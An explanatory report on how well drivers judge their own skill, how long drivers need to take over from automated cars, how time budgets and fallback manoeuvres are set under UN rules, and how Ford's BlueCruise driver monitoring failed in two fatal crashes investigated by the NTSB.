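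Gignac and Zajenkowski's result depends on how they converted people's answers. Participants marked one of 25 boxes, which the researchers converted to IQ scores from 40 to 160 in equal steps. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects that somebody who ticks box 20 probably means "around the 80th percentile", an IQ of about 112, but the conversion made it 135, the 99th percentile. This would hide errors among low scorers and inflate them among high scorers, which could make the scatter look even. Hiller admits that he hasn't tested what people had in mind. Driving researchers face the same difficulty when they subtract an examiner's mark from a driver's answer on a five-point scale, because nobody knows whether the driver and the examiner place "good" the same distance above "average".

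The most thorough test is by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. They repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 3,500 people each and compared two mathematical models. In both models, people who are unsure how they did rely on what they expected beforehand, which by itself raises low scorers' estimates. The simpler model treats everyone as equally good at telling whether an answer was right, while in the other, low scorers are worse at it, as Kruger and Dunning proposed.

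The model with poorer insight among low scorers fitted better on both tests. In its best fit to the grammar test, the lowest scorers misjudged whether they were right on 45% of their answers, and the highest scorers on 35%. On the logic test, the figures were 50%, which is no better than chance, and 35%. So even the best performers were not very good at telling when they had made a mistake.

Jansen and colleagues found strong statistical evidence for the difference, but accounting for it barely improved the predictions. Letting insight vary with score reduced the squared prediction error by about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. When they plotted the results by quarter, as earlier researchers had, the two models looked almost identical.

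The argument continues. The subtitle of Gignac (2024), *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, calls the influence "negligible" and confines it to "a limited segment of the population". The website ClearerThinking confirmed the pattern in its own study but had doubts about what it means. On present evidence, low performers on some written tests probably do judge themselves a little less accurately, and this accounts for only a small part of the gap in the well-known graphs.

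It is still unclear whether the gap in driving is real or produced by measurement. Jansen and colleagues planned for about 4,000 people per test because their simulations showed they needed that many, but the largest road test described earlier had only 270. Driving also differs from taking a grammar test because other drivers sometimes signal a mistake by sounding their horns.

### What people mean by a good driver

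Suppose one driver judges her skill by never having frightened a passenger and another by getting across town in twenty minutes. Both can call themselves excellent and be right by their own standards, but an examiner would score them on the same criteria.

*I am a better driver than you think* (Roy and Liersch, 2013) reports four experiments with more than 600 students in California. In the first, 88 students placed their driving at the 70th percentile on average but thought other people would place it at the 65th. They then ranked seven skills, such as alertness, braking and signalling, by importance, once for themselves and once as they thought others would. The two rankings agreed only partly. The students also gave themselves 81 out of 100 for the skill they considered most important and 63 for the least important. They may have practised the skills they valued, or come to value those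 they were already good at.

If the expected disagreement comes from differing definitions, it should shrink when the question is more precise. In the second experiment, students who rated their driving in general expected others to place them 6.0 points lower, while students who rated one specific skill expected a difference of 2.4 points. The smaller difference fits this explanation, but the two groups did not differ reliably.

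The third experiment is the most useful for correcting drivers' beliefs, because it showed that reading a definition of good driving was not enough to make people adopt it. Roy and Liersch divided 304 students into three groups. The first group simply rated their driving and expected others to place them 5.4 points lower. The second group first read a ten-point description of good driving from the National Safety Council, an American safety organisation, and still expected a difference of 5.0. The researchers told the third group to use the description, and its difference was only 1.3.

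Students who used the official definition still placed themselves at the 69th percentile, compared with the 72nd for those who had never seen it, a difference that could easily be chance. The definition did make them expect more agreement from other people.

In the last experiment, 44 of 80 students expected others to rate them lower than they rated themselves. Fewer than half of these students thought that only their own rating was correct. Many people who rate themselves highly therefore seem to accept that others could reasonably disagree.

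Roy and Liersch did not measure how well the students drove, so nobody knows how many of them were wrong. They also point out that most people can be better than average if a few are very bad. In the invented crash example, the average is 0.096 crashes a year and 90% of drivers do better than that. A few very bad drivers cannot explain the percentile answers, though, because only half of a group can be in its upper half. Differing definitions of good driving don't fully explain the students' high opinion of themselves, because the students expected even other people to place them above the 60th percentile.

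The difference that matters most for safety is between handling a car well and driving it carefully. The Finnish survey behind *Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers* asked 1,058 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, about both. These are the correlations with what they reported doing on the road:

| Reported behaviour | Self-rated handling skill | Self-rated safety skill |
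|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violations | +0.30 | −0.60 |
| Aggressive violations | +0.34 | −0.51 |
| Errors | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Lapses | −0.23 | −0.12 |

Drivers who had driven more kilometres rated their handling higher and their safety skills lower, so the pride that comes with experience may be mainly in handling. However, the survey compared different drivers rather than following the same ones as they gained experience.

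Part of the −0.60 comes from asking about the same thing twice. The safety skills listed include keeping to the speed limit, and the questions about violations cover breaking traffic rules. The survey also had no crash data. Only about a third of the 3,000 people who received it replied, and the most reckless drivers may have been the least likely to do so.

Some of the gap between drivers' and examiners' ratings therefore reflects disagreement about what counts as good driving. A young man who takes bends fast and precisely may fail a road test for speeding and still be right that he controls the car well.

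### When the cause matters to a designer

Many design decisions don't depend on why self-ratings are inaccurate. An engineer choosing a time budget for takeover needs to know how long drivers take and how well they then steer and brake. A driver's belief that two seconds is enough is a poor substitute, whether he believes this because he can't see his own mistakes or because he is thinking of how well he corners. Drivers' self-ratings are also a poor reason for a carmaker to leave out attention checks for those who say they don't need them, or for an approval authority to accept that people will switch the system off when they don't feel up to supervising it.

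All of these decisions depend only on how weakly self-ratings track true skill. The students' answers in Roy and Liersch's experiments typically varied by about 18 percentile points. With that much variation, the slope of 0.2 in the invented example corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 between self-placement and true rank. If a carmaker picked the quarter of buyers who rated themselves lowest, just under 40% would be in the worst quarter of drivers, compared with 25% if it picked buyers at random. It would miss about 60% of the drivers in that worst quarter.

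The cause does matter to anyone trying to change what drivers believe. Drivers who don't notice their mistakes might benefit from seeing recordings of them. Drivers who know they tailgate but think it's fine for someone with quick reactions would see no mistake in a recording, so an instructor would first have to persuade them to judge their driving by a different standard. A leaflet defining good driving would probably do little to persuade them, judging by the students who read the National Safety Council's description and went on using their own.

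Whether the gap is real also matters when a designer wants special safeguards for the least skilled drivers because they are the least aware of their limits. The evidence that the least skilled people are less aware comes from grammar and logic tests, and even there the difference is small. Poor drivers may still need more protection simply because they drive badly, regardless of how well they judge their own skill.

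Finally, one bad test is not enough for an instructor to tell a driver that he overrates himself, since the driver may just have had a bad day. The driver should take a second test first.

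## Predicting takeover performance and setting the time allowed

Bad drivers may need longer than other people to take over from an automated car, whether or not they know they drive badly. If so, an engineer who bases the time allowed on tests of average volunteers will give some owners too little.

### Drivers with several crashes brake later

The most direct evidence comes from a simulator experiment with 48 drivers on an urban road about 10 kilometres long. They drove manually, then switched to automation at 50 km/h. When the automation detected a broken-down car in its lane, it issued a takeover request. Other cars or motorcycles on both sides left little room to swerve.

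Each driver faced nine of these emergencies. The time budget was 3, 4 or 5 seconds, and before each emergency the driver was reading the news, watching a video or doing no task. The researchers asked drivers to give the news or the video their full attention and told them they didn't need to watch the road.

Drivers with three or more past crashes took longer to brake than those with two or fewer. Reading or watching a video slowed both groups, and the two tasks seemed about equally demanding. Both the time allowed and the task affected how safe the takeovers were.

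Three or more crashes are a much better sign of a bad driver than one or more. In the invented population of 1,000 drivers, high-risk drivers made up only 19% of those with at least one crash in five years and 63% of those with three or more. But some people in the experiment may have had three crashes because they had driven for decades or covered long distances.

The researchers concluded that the drivers with more crashes were worse at perceiving hazards. Late braking fits that explanation, but a driver who sees the broken-down car at once and looks for a gap before braking will also brake late.

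The experiment did not measure self-rated skill, so it is evidence that people with bad records may need more time, but it can't show that overconfidence slows them down. A driver with three crashes who knows he is slow to spot trouble may brake just as late as one who thinks he is excellent.

### Driving style carries over into takeovers

A carmaker usually doesn't know an owner's crash record, but the car can record how its owner drives. *Once a driver, always a driver* (de Winter, Verschoor and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such recordings could help predict takeover performance, using 38 Porsche employees aged 40 or under in a simulator on a moving platform. The participants first drove manually in three sessions, while the researchers measured how closely they followed other cars, how they changed lanes and how fast they drove.

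In a later session, usually on another day, the participants watched a television comedy while the car drove itself at 130 km/h. Six times, roadworks blocked the lane and the car prompted them to take over, with 5, 7 or 20 seconds to do so.

People who kept a longer gap when following a car on a rural road also took over more cautiously, slowing down more (a correlation of 0.45) and keeping a larger time margin before the roadworks (0.43). People who changed lanes quickly in manual driving also tended to do so after a takeover request (0.66). These relationships remained after the researchers adjusted for driving experience, though the lane-change correlation fell to 0.48.

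With so few participants, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.7. The driving measures were also poor predictors of how soon people put their hands on the wheel. That movement is close to a reflex, and de Winter and colleagues add that a single reaction time is an unreliable measure of a person. A record of someone's driving may therefore help predict what they do once they have taken the wheel, but it is a poor predictor of how long they need to take it.

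In the AAA Foundation's survey, drivers who considered themselves more skilful than others reported more tailgating. Together, the two findings don't establish that confident drivers leave themselves less room in a takeover. Nobody has shown this in a single group of people, and two moderate relationships like these can easily exist without any relationship between confidence and takeovers.

Fast or aggressive driving isn't always a bad sign either. In the Porsche study, more experienced drivers drove faster but changed lanes more gradually. De Winter and colleagues also cite a small experiment in which 8 drivers classed as aggressive braked less hard after a takeover than 12 regular drivers, a result its researchers had not expected.

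### Confidence in one's own takeovers

For conditional automation, the belief that matters most is drivers' belief that they can step in fast enough. Very little research has compared this belief with how well the same drivers then take over.

The closest work is *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025). In a simulator, 57 drivers each did nine takeovers on a motorway with a 100 km/h limit. The car signalled the driver to take over seven seconds before it would reach two crashed vehicles. Until then, the drivers were doing a memory task. The difficulty of the task and the amount of traffic varied.

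After each takeover, drivers rated from 1 to 5 how capable they had felt and how demanding the situation had been. The researchers subtracted the second score from the first and called the result perceived spare capacity. When they averaged the takeovers at each level of spare capacity, the results lay close to a straight line:

average takeover time = 3.01 − 0.33 × perceived spare capacity

For example, drivers who rated their capability 4 and the demand 2 had a spare capacity of 2, for which the line gives about 2.4 seconds. With the ratings reversed, it gives 3.7 seconds.

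The line fits the averages almost perfectly but predicts individual takeovers badly. Spare capacity accounted for only 13% of the variation between them, and the typical error was about 1.2 seconds. Averaging hides this variation because fast and slow responses at the same level of spare capacity cancel out.

Thirteen facts about the driver, including age, annual distance, trust in the car and self-rated skill, predicted takeover time far less well than spare capacity did. On their own they accounted for about 1% of the variation, and adding them to spare capacity did not significantly improve the prediction. The question about general skill could not have revealed much, because it offered only three answers and few people called themselves inexperienced. Drivers also responded to 16 statements about takeovers specifically, such as whether controlling the car had been easy, but their answers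 hardly helped to predict takeover time either.

None of this shows whether drivers overestimate how well they take over, because they gave all of these ratings after taking over. Someone who has just reacted slowly may notice and rate themselves lower. One statement about capability was "I responded to the takeover request promptly", which is close to asking people for their takeover time. A car would also need the rating before it issued the request.

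Drivers who trusted the car more also tended to report more spare capacity, perhaps because they were more relaxed about the takeover. A rating that seems to show self-confidence can therefore partly reflect confidence in the car.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) draws on the same experiment. Drivers rated their satisfaction with each takeover and said how many seconds they would have added to the time budget or taken away. Those with more spare capacity generally gave better ratings and followed safer paths. But the paper notes that drivers' opinions of a takeover can differ from objective measures of it, and that researchers have not studied this difference well.

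To properly test whether confidence predicts takeover performance, researchers would need to ask drivers before their first takeover whether they expect to avoid an obstacle five seconds ahead, and then see whether they do. Until somebody does this with enough drivers, carmakers have no good reason to give confident drivers less time to take over.

### The situation matters more than the driver's age

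Other researchers have tried to predict takeovers mainly from the situation. In *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018) built statistical models from 753 simulator takeovers and checked them against 729 more from five other experiments. The models predicted takeover time and the probability of a crash accurately, but predicted only moderately well whether the driver would brake.

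The time budget, the amount of traffic and the number of takeovers a driver had already done had a strong influence. The driver's age, the lane and the activity before the request explained much less. The models did not include driving skill or crash records, so they can't be used to tell whether bad drivers are slower.

Volunteers who do nine takeovers in an hour or two get better at them, whereas an owner may go for months without an urgent request. The first attempt therefore most resembles real life, and designers who rely on an average over all nine will probably expect drivers to take over faster than they will on the road. Training might narrow that difference.

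Findings are mixed on whether older drivers take over more slowly. Liang and colleagues' review of 100 articles cites one experiment in which older drivers took 4.3 seconds to take over after reading and younger drivers took 3.6 seconds. In another experiment, age made no significant difference, but traffic did. Young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds on a quiet road and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic.

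Test conditions make a large difference too. Drivers averaged only 1.1 seconds in 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded during field tests in California. They were there to test the cars, so they were probably much readier to take over than a private owner watching a film.

### How much time is left for reacting

A time budget of five seconds gives the driver less than five seconds to react, because the car also needs time and distance to stop.

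Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle and issues a takeover request T seconds before it would get there. The obstacle is then v × T metres away. If the driver takes t seconds to start braking, the car covers v × t metres in that time. Braking with a constant deceleration a takes another v²/(2a) metres. To stop in time, the driver needs

v × t + v²/(2a) ≤ v × T

Dividing by v gives the longest reaction time that still avoids a collision:

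t = T − v/(2a)

The speed must be in metres per second, so 50 km/h is 13.9 m/s. With firm braking of 6 m/s² on a dry road, v/(2a) is about 1.2 seconds, so a five-second time budget leaves 3.8 seconds for reacting. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 m/s, it leaves only 2.2 seconds.

| Time budget | Left at 50 km/h | Left at 80 km/h | Left at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.8 s | 1.1 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 s | 3.8 s | 3.1 s | 2.2 s |
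| 7 s | 5.8 s | 5.1 s | 4.2 s |
| 10 s | 8.8 s | 8.1 s | 7.2 s |

The table shows how hard the shortest time budget was for the 48 drivers on the urban road. With so little time, a small delay in braking matters a great deal. A driver who had three seconds at 50 km/h and needed two of them to start braking would still hit the broken-down car at about 18 km/h.

On a wet road, where the driver might brake at only 4 m/s², a seven-second budget at 120 km/h leaves 2.8 seconds instead of 4.2. The formula also assumes that braking reaches full strength immediately. Measured takeover times usually end when the driver has only begun to press the brake, so the real margin is smaller than the table shows. A driver who can change lanes safely may not need to stop, but nobody can count on an empty lane, and a driver who has just looked up will find it hard to check for one.

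### Planning for the slowest drivers

Takeover times average about three seconds, but some are much longer. According to the review, the averages of individual studies range from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. A designer who allows only the average time will leave too little for a large minority of drivers.

An invented example shows how large that minority can be. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The median is 2.5 seconds, and the standard deviation of the logarithms, σ, is 0.4. The time that covers a given share of takeovers is then

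median × e^(z × σ)

where z comes from the standard bell curve and is 2.33 for 99%. This gives 2.5 × e^(0.93), or about 6.3 seconds. If a second group of drivers is slightly slower, with a median of 3.0 seconds, the figure is 7.6.

| Share of takeovers covered | Median 2.5 s | Median 3.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 s | 3.0 s |
| 90% | 4.2 s | 5.0 s |
| 99% | 6.3 s | 7.6 s |
| 99.9% | 8.6 s | 10.3 s |

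The two groups differ by half a second at the median and by 1.3 seconds at the 99th percentile. A seven-second budget at 120 km/h leaves 4.2 seconds for reacting, so about 10% of the first group and about 20% of the second would be too slow to stop. The difference between the groups therefore matters, even though half a second between typical drivers might look unimportant in a small experiment.

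To cover 99% of takeovers at that speed, the budget would have to be 6.3 + 2.8, or about 9.1 seconds, for the first group and 10.4 seconds for the second. Even that may not be enough, because if 10,000 cars each issue ten urgent requests a year, drivers will fail to react in time to 1,000 of them. Covering 99.9% takes more than two further seconds, and no budget covers everybody, since some drivers will be asleep or ill.

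The tail in this example depends entirely on the choice of σ. An experiment with 50 people can't measure the 99th percentile reliably, so designers need large samples. They should look at each person's first takeover. They should also report how many people failed to respond, because leaving those people out makes the tail look shorter than it is.

### A fixed budget or one adapted to the driver

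A fixed time budget is easy to test, and owners can learn what to expect. Liang's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, gives a figure of ten seconds for Mercedes-Benz cars on the road, compared with the seven common in research. At 120 km/h, the extra three seconds raise the time left to react from 4.2 to 7.2 seconds. In the invented example, the share of drivers who react too slowly drops from 10% to 0.4% in the faster group and from 20% to 1.4% in the slower one.

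Researchers have recommended time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Some of this disagreement reflects differences in speed and traffic, but some comes from which budgets they chose to test. Liang and colleagues' review lists nine experiments that compared several budgets, and in six of them the researchers recommended the longest one they had tested. They might well have recommended longer budgets if they had tested them.

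People also respond more slowly when they have more time. In one experiment in the review, average takeover time was 2.1 seconds with a three-second budget, 3.0 with seven and 3.5 with eleven. Drivers with the longer budgets still had far more time left for the manoeuvre, so their slower responses don't make those budgets worse. But a designer can't measure takeover times under a short budget and assume that they will stay the same under a longer one.

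If the time allowed is very long, the car may ask for help well before the driver can see any reason for it, and the driver may mistake the request for a false alarm and ignore it. People also differ in how much time they prefer. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

An adaptive budget would vary with the driver and the situation. The review proposes adding two parts together:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

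The buffer is the time left for steering, braking and settling the car. The average buffer in the review is 6.0 seconds, based on the time budgets that earlier experiments recommended, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. These averages cover very different situations. If the driver has to stop for an obstacle, the stopping formula gives a minimum buffer of v/(2a), which is 2.8 seconds at 120 km/h on a dry road and 4.2 seconds on a wet one.

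Predicting the first part is much harder. De Winter and colleagues cite a system that used drivers' gaze, their activity and the traffic to predict bad takeovers. It could have warned of 63% of them in advance, and would have given no warning in 87% of the adequate ones. If 10 out of 100 takeovers would go badly, such a system would catch about 6, miss about 4 and give about 12 unnecessary warnings. These predictions could help decide when to remind a driver to sit up, but they aren't accurate enough to justify giving any driver less time to take over.

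Sensor range also limits how much time the car can give the driver. At 120 km/h, the car travels 333 metres in ten seconds. If the sensors recognise the lorry only at 200 metres, the driver has only six seconds, even if they need longer. Liang therefore limits adaptive time budgets to takeovers the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, roadworks or severe weather. When something suddenly blocks the lane, the car needs an automatic fallback.

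Adapting the time budget only to drivers known to be slow would have limited benefit. Suppose one driver in ten belongs to the slower group in the invented example. With seven seconds at 120 km/h, that group would account for only 19% of the drivers who were too slow to stop. The rest would be drivers the car had classed as normal who happened to respond slowly that time.

The safest way to adapt the time allowed is to start from a minimum that suits drivers who are slow to take over, and only lengthen it. An unnecessarily early request is a nuisance and may reduce trust, but a late one can cause a crash. Neither a high self-rating nor a clean record is strong enough evidence for going below the minimum.

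### A car that stops if nobody responds

No time budget is long enough for everyone, so the car needs a way to reach safety without the driver. In the earlier motorway example, the car could stop itself just short of the lorry by braking at a steady rate of only 2.4 m/s² from the moment of the request.

Slowing down early also gives the driver more time. If the car is seven seconds from an obstacle and holds a constant 120 km/h, the driver has 4.2 seconds to react before having to brake at 6 m/s². If the car slows by 2 m/s² from the start, this rises to about 8.5 seconds. Forecasting the driver's takeover time is unlikely to gain as much, and slowing early helps confident and nervous drivers alike. However, the car must recognise the obstacle, and traffic behind must have room to slow down.

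A car needs much more road if it waits at full speed before stopping. Suppose it gives the driver ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² if the driver hasn't responded. Braking adds v/(2a) to the time budget, where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. At 120 km/h this is 4.2 seconds, so the car has to issue its request 14.2 seconds, or about 470 metres, before the obstacle. If its sensors can't detect the obstacle from that far away, it has to start slowing while the driver is still responding.

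*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. It calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and its duration the "transition phase". If the driver fails to resume control during this phase, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", an automatic procedure for minimising danger in traffic. It must do the same if the car or its automation suffers a severe failure. The car must also suspend whatever the driver was watching on its built-in displays as soon as the request begins.

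Under the regulation, a collision risk is imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent the collision. For a car approaching a stationary lorry at 120 km/h, that point comes 3.3 seconds before impact. The car must then make an emergency manoeuvre to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. The automation also must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. So a car approved under these rules would still have to respond to the lorry if its driver was slow to put the tablet down.

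Stopping is also dangerous, particularly on a motorway. In its *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests*, the UK government calls the minimum risk manoeuvre "the final option", because a car that stops in its lane endangers vehicles approaching from behind. It proposes making drivers legally responsible for responding to the takeover request. That may discourage drivers from ignoring the request, but it won't help those who try to respond and are slow. The 2023 version of the UN regulation also provides for cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to stop on a hard shoulder.

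In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes systems that need a person as a fallback from those that don't. When a system needs one, the car must check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself into a "mitigated risk condition".

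According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), UN Regulation No. 185, one of the new texts, enters into force on its specified date except in any countries that have objected or said that they do not intend to apply it.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explains that the new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the carmaker's safety management, monitoring of cars in use and a "safety case". A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. For a car that asks people to take over, it should show how long the slowest drivers needed on their first attempt and what the car did when a driver never responded. An average takeover time from a few dozen practised volunteers would not be enough.

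## Checking that a supervising driver is attentive

Under partial automation, the car may crash without first issuing a takeover request. How long the driver has to react then depends on whether they were already watching the road, so the designer needs a way to make sure they are.

### Why a promise to watch is not enough

The simplest safeguard is to make the driver responsible for paying attention, without adding any other check. Ford does this in part. The owner's manual for its Mustang Mach-E, an electric SUV with a hands-free partial automation system called BlueCruise, makes drivers responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times.

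In February 2024, a man using BlueCruise in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary car at about 75 mph (120 km/h). According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said "he was definitely paying attention to the road". The camera in his car had recorded him looking at the road for about one of the last five seconds before the crash. These details come from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not order them.

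The driver may well have been sincere, because someone following directions on a screen looks up repeatedly and may remember doing so without realising how short each look was.

Drivers can also sincerely promise to pay attention, then stop doing so as they get used to the car. The NTSB cites an IIHS survey of people who regularly used partial automation from three manufacturers. They were more likely to do other things while using it than while driving manually, and they thought it was safer to do so. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating the system as fully self-driving.

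Research in several industries has found that people are poor at monitoring automation for long periods. Even a driver who rightly thinks he steers and brakes well has no good reason to think he can watch a car do both for an hour without losing attention.

### What the sensors measure

A driver monitoring system checks for signs of attention instead of relying on the driver's promise to pay attention. The oldest common method uses a sensor that measures steering torque, the twisting force the driver's hands apply to the wheel. The sensor is cheap, but it detects only that something is pulling on the wheel. A driver can satisfy it by holding the wheel while reading a phone, or by hanging a weight on the wheel. It also gives false alarms, because an attentive driver with a light grip on a straight road applies very little force.

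On a 2016 trip that ended in a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected torque from the driver on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time. In a more recent study that the NTSB cites, drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph.

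Cameras can measure head pose, the direction the driver's face points. This still works when sunglasses hide the eyes. But a driver can read a phone in their lap by lowering their eyes and hardly moving their head.

Measuring gaze is more precise. The camera usually shines infrared light on the driver's face, and software works out where the eyes are pointing from the pupils and the reflections on the eyes, then assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, the instrument panel or the central screen. The 2022 Mach-E classifies drivers as attentive only when their gaze is on the windscreen. The system's estimate of gaze direction can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 6.6 centimetres at the distance of the windscreen's lower edge. When the driver looks near that edge, a small error can change whether the car classifies them as attentive.

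Cameras can also track the eyelids. Long blinks, or eyes that are mostly closed for a large share of a minute, suggest that the driver is drowsy. The camera system in the 2022 Mach-E was designed to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford had a separate feature that detected drowsiness from the way a person steered, so it didn't work while the automation was steering.

### From detection to lockout

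Whichever sensor a car uses, its designer has to decide how long the driver may look away before the car reacts. The 2022 Mach-E allows five seconds, during which it covers 167 metres at 120 km/h. A shorter limit catches more distracted drivers but also annoys people who are checking a mirror or looking for a gap in the next lane.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a car checks its driver 100 times an hour and the driver is inattentive during 5 of those checks. If the system catches 90% of these lapses and wrongly flags 5% of the other 95 checks, it gives about nine warnings an hour, and half of them are false. Many drivers would soon stop taking the warnings seriously. If the car waits longer before deciding, it might wrongly flag only 1% of the 95 checks, or about one an hour, but catch only three of the five lapses.

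After the five seconds, the Mach-E displays a warning message on the instrument panel. It also chimes immediately if the driver is looking anywhere other than the panel. If the driver keeps looking at the panel, the chime follows three seconds later, so at 120 km/h that driver can travel 267 metres in the eight seconds before it sounds.

The warnings then escalate to a continuous sound and a vibration. But the five-second timer restarts whenever the camera detects the driver looking at the road, even for 0.2 seconds. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for an entire journey without a warning, while watching the road 4% of the time.

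If the driver does not respond to any warning, the Mach-E brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane markings. This protects a driver who has fainted, but a false alarm at this stage could leave a nearly stationary car in a motorway lane. The car should therefore brake only after several different warnings have failed.

The last step is a lockout, which stops the driver from using the automation for some time, usually the rest of the trip. The NTSB describes no lockout in its account of Ford's sequence. Without one, a driver who needs a warning every few minutes can continue that way without losing the automation. A mistaken lockout also does less harm than mistaken braking, since the driver just has to drive the car. A designer can therefore set the lockout to trigger after a few warnings, even if the driver responded to each of them, provided that the car waits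 until the driver is watching and steering before it switches the automation off.

### San Antonio

The San Antonio crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, on an interstate highway with a 70 mph limit. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in hands-free mode. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane, and the NTSB could not establish why. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times that at which Texas presumes a driver is intoxicated.

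The road was straight and lit, and the Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

The driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at these places in turn:

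| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver's looks at the road add up to one second, although the NTSB's report elsewhere puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds. Each look restarted the timer. The car classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no further warning.

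Glances this short can be enough to spot a hazard, but mainly when people expect one, and drivers are unlikely to expect a stopped car on a quiet interstate at ten at night. In laboratory work that the NTSB cites, people saw road scenes for less than half a second. They could detect hazards when half of the scenes contained one, but they missed 57% of the hazards when only 1% of the scenes did.

The driver probably also didn't know how much the system depended on him to brake for stopped vehicles. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control, the part of the system that keeps a safe distance, is designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles. At long range, its sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid needless sudden braking. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on, but Ford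 would not expect it to recognise a stationary car at that speed at night.

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was using BlueCruise on an interstate in Philadelphia, travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and killed both men, one standing in the road and the other getting out of his car. Again, neither the car nor the driver braked or steered.

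The car warned the driver to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, it recorded her gaze as on the windscreen the whole time and classed her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph the camera took two seconds before the crash shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators tested whether the camera could have missed a phone on top of the steering wheel. They put a man of similar height in the driver's seat of the same model, in the same position, and had him look at a phone held there. The system recorded him as looking through the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see what is between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

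She had also been drinking. From a hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash, the NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL when she crashed. Pennsylvania's limit is 0.08. A blood test also found cannabis. The road was clear for at least 160 metres before the Elantra, which gave her about five seconds to see it at her speed and would have given her eight at the speed limit. A car ahead of her that swerved out of the way may have blocked her view for part of that time. The Ford's sensors detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact.

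Prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. The case was still pending in April 2026, with no trial date, according to *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer* (Funk, 2026).

### The findings and Ford's reply

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction. The driver had relied too much on the automation and disengaged from driving, which led to the distraction. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane also contributed to the crash.

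The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction that arose because she relied too much on the automation and misused it. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's design. BlueCruise did not require drivers to use the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, and even with the feature on, drivers could set the car to travel up to 20 mph over the limit.

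The agency recommended that Ford change the monitoring in its new cars to add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and warn drivers in several ways, early enough that they don't look away for long. It also recommended that Ford keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and limit speeding. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, to require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. It also recommended that these cars record what the automation was doing and notify the manufacturer of a serious crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum.

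Ford promised to consider the recommendations seriously. Its statement, quoted in Noble's *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, points out that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is consistent with the report, but it doesn't answer the NTSB's objection to the design of the monitoring system, which worked as designed.

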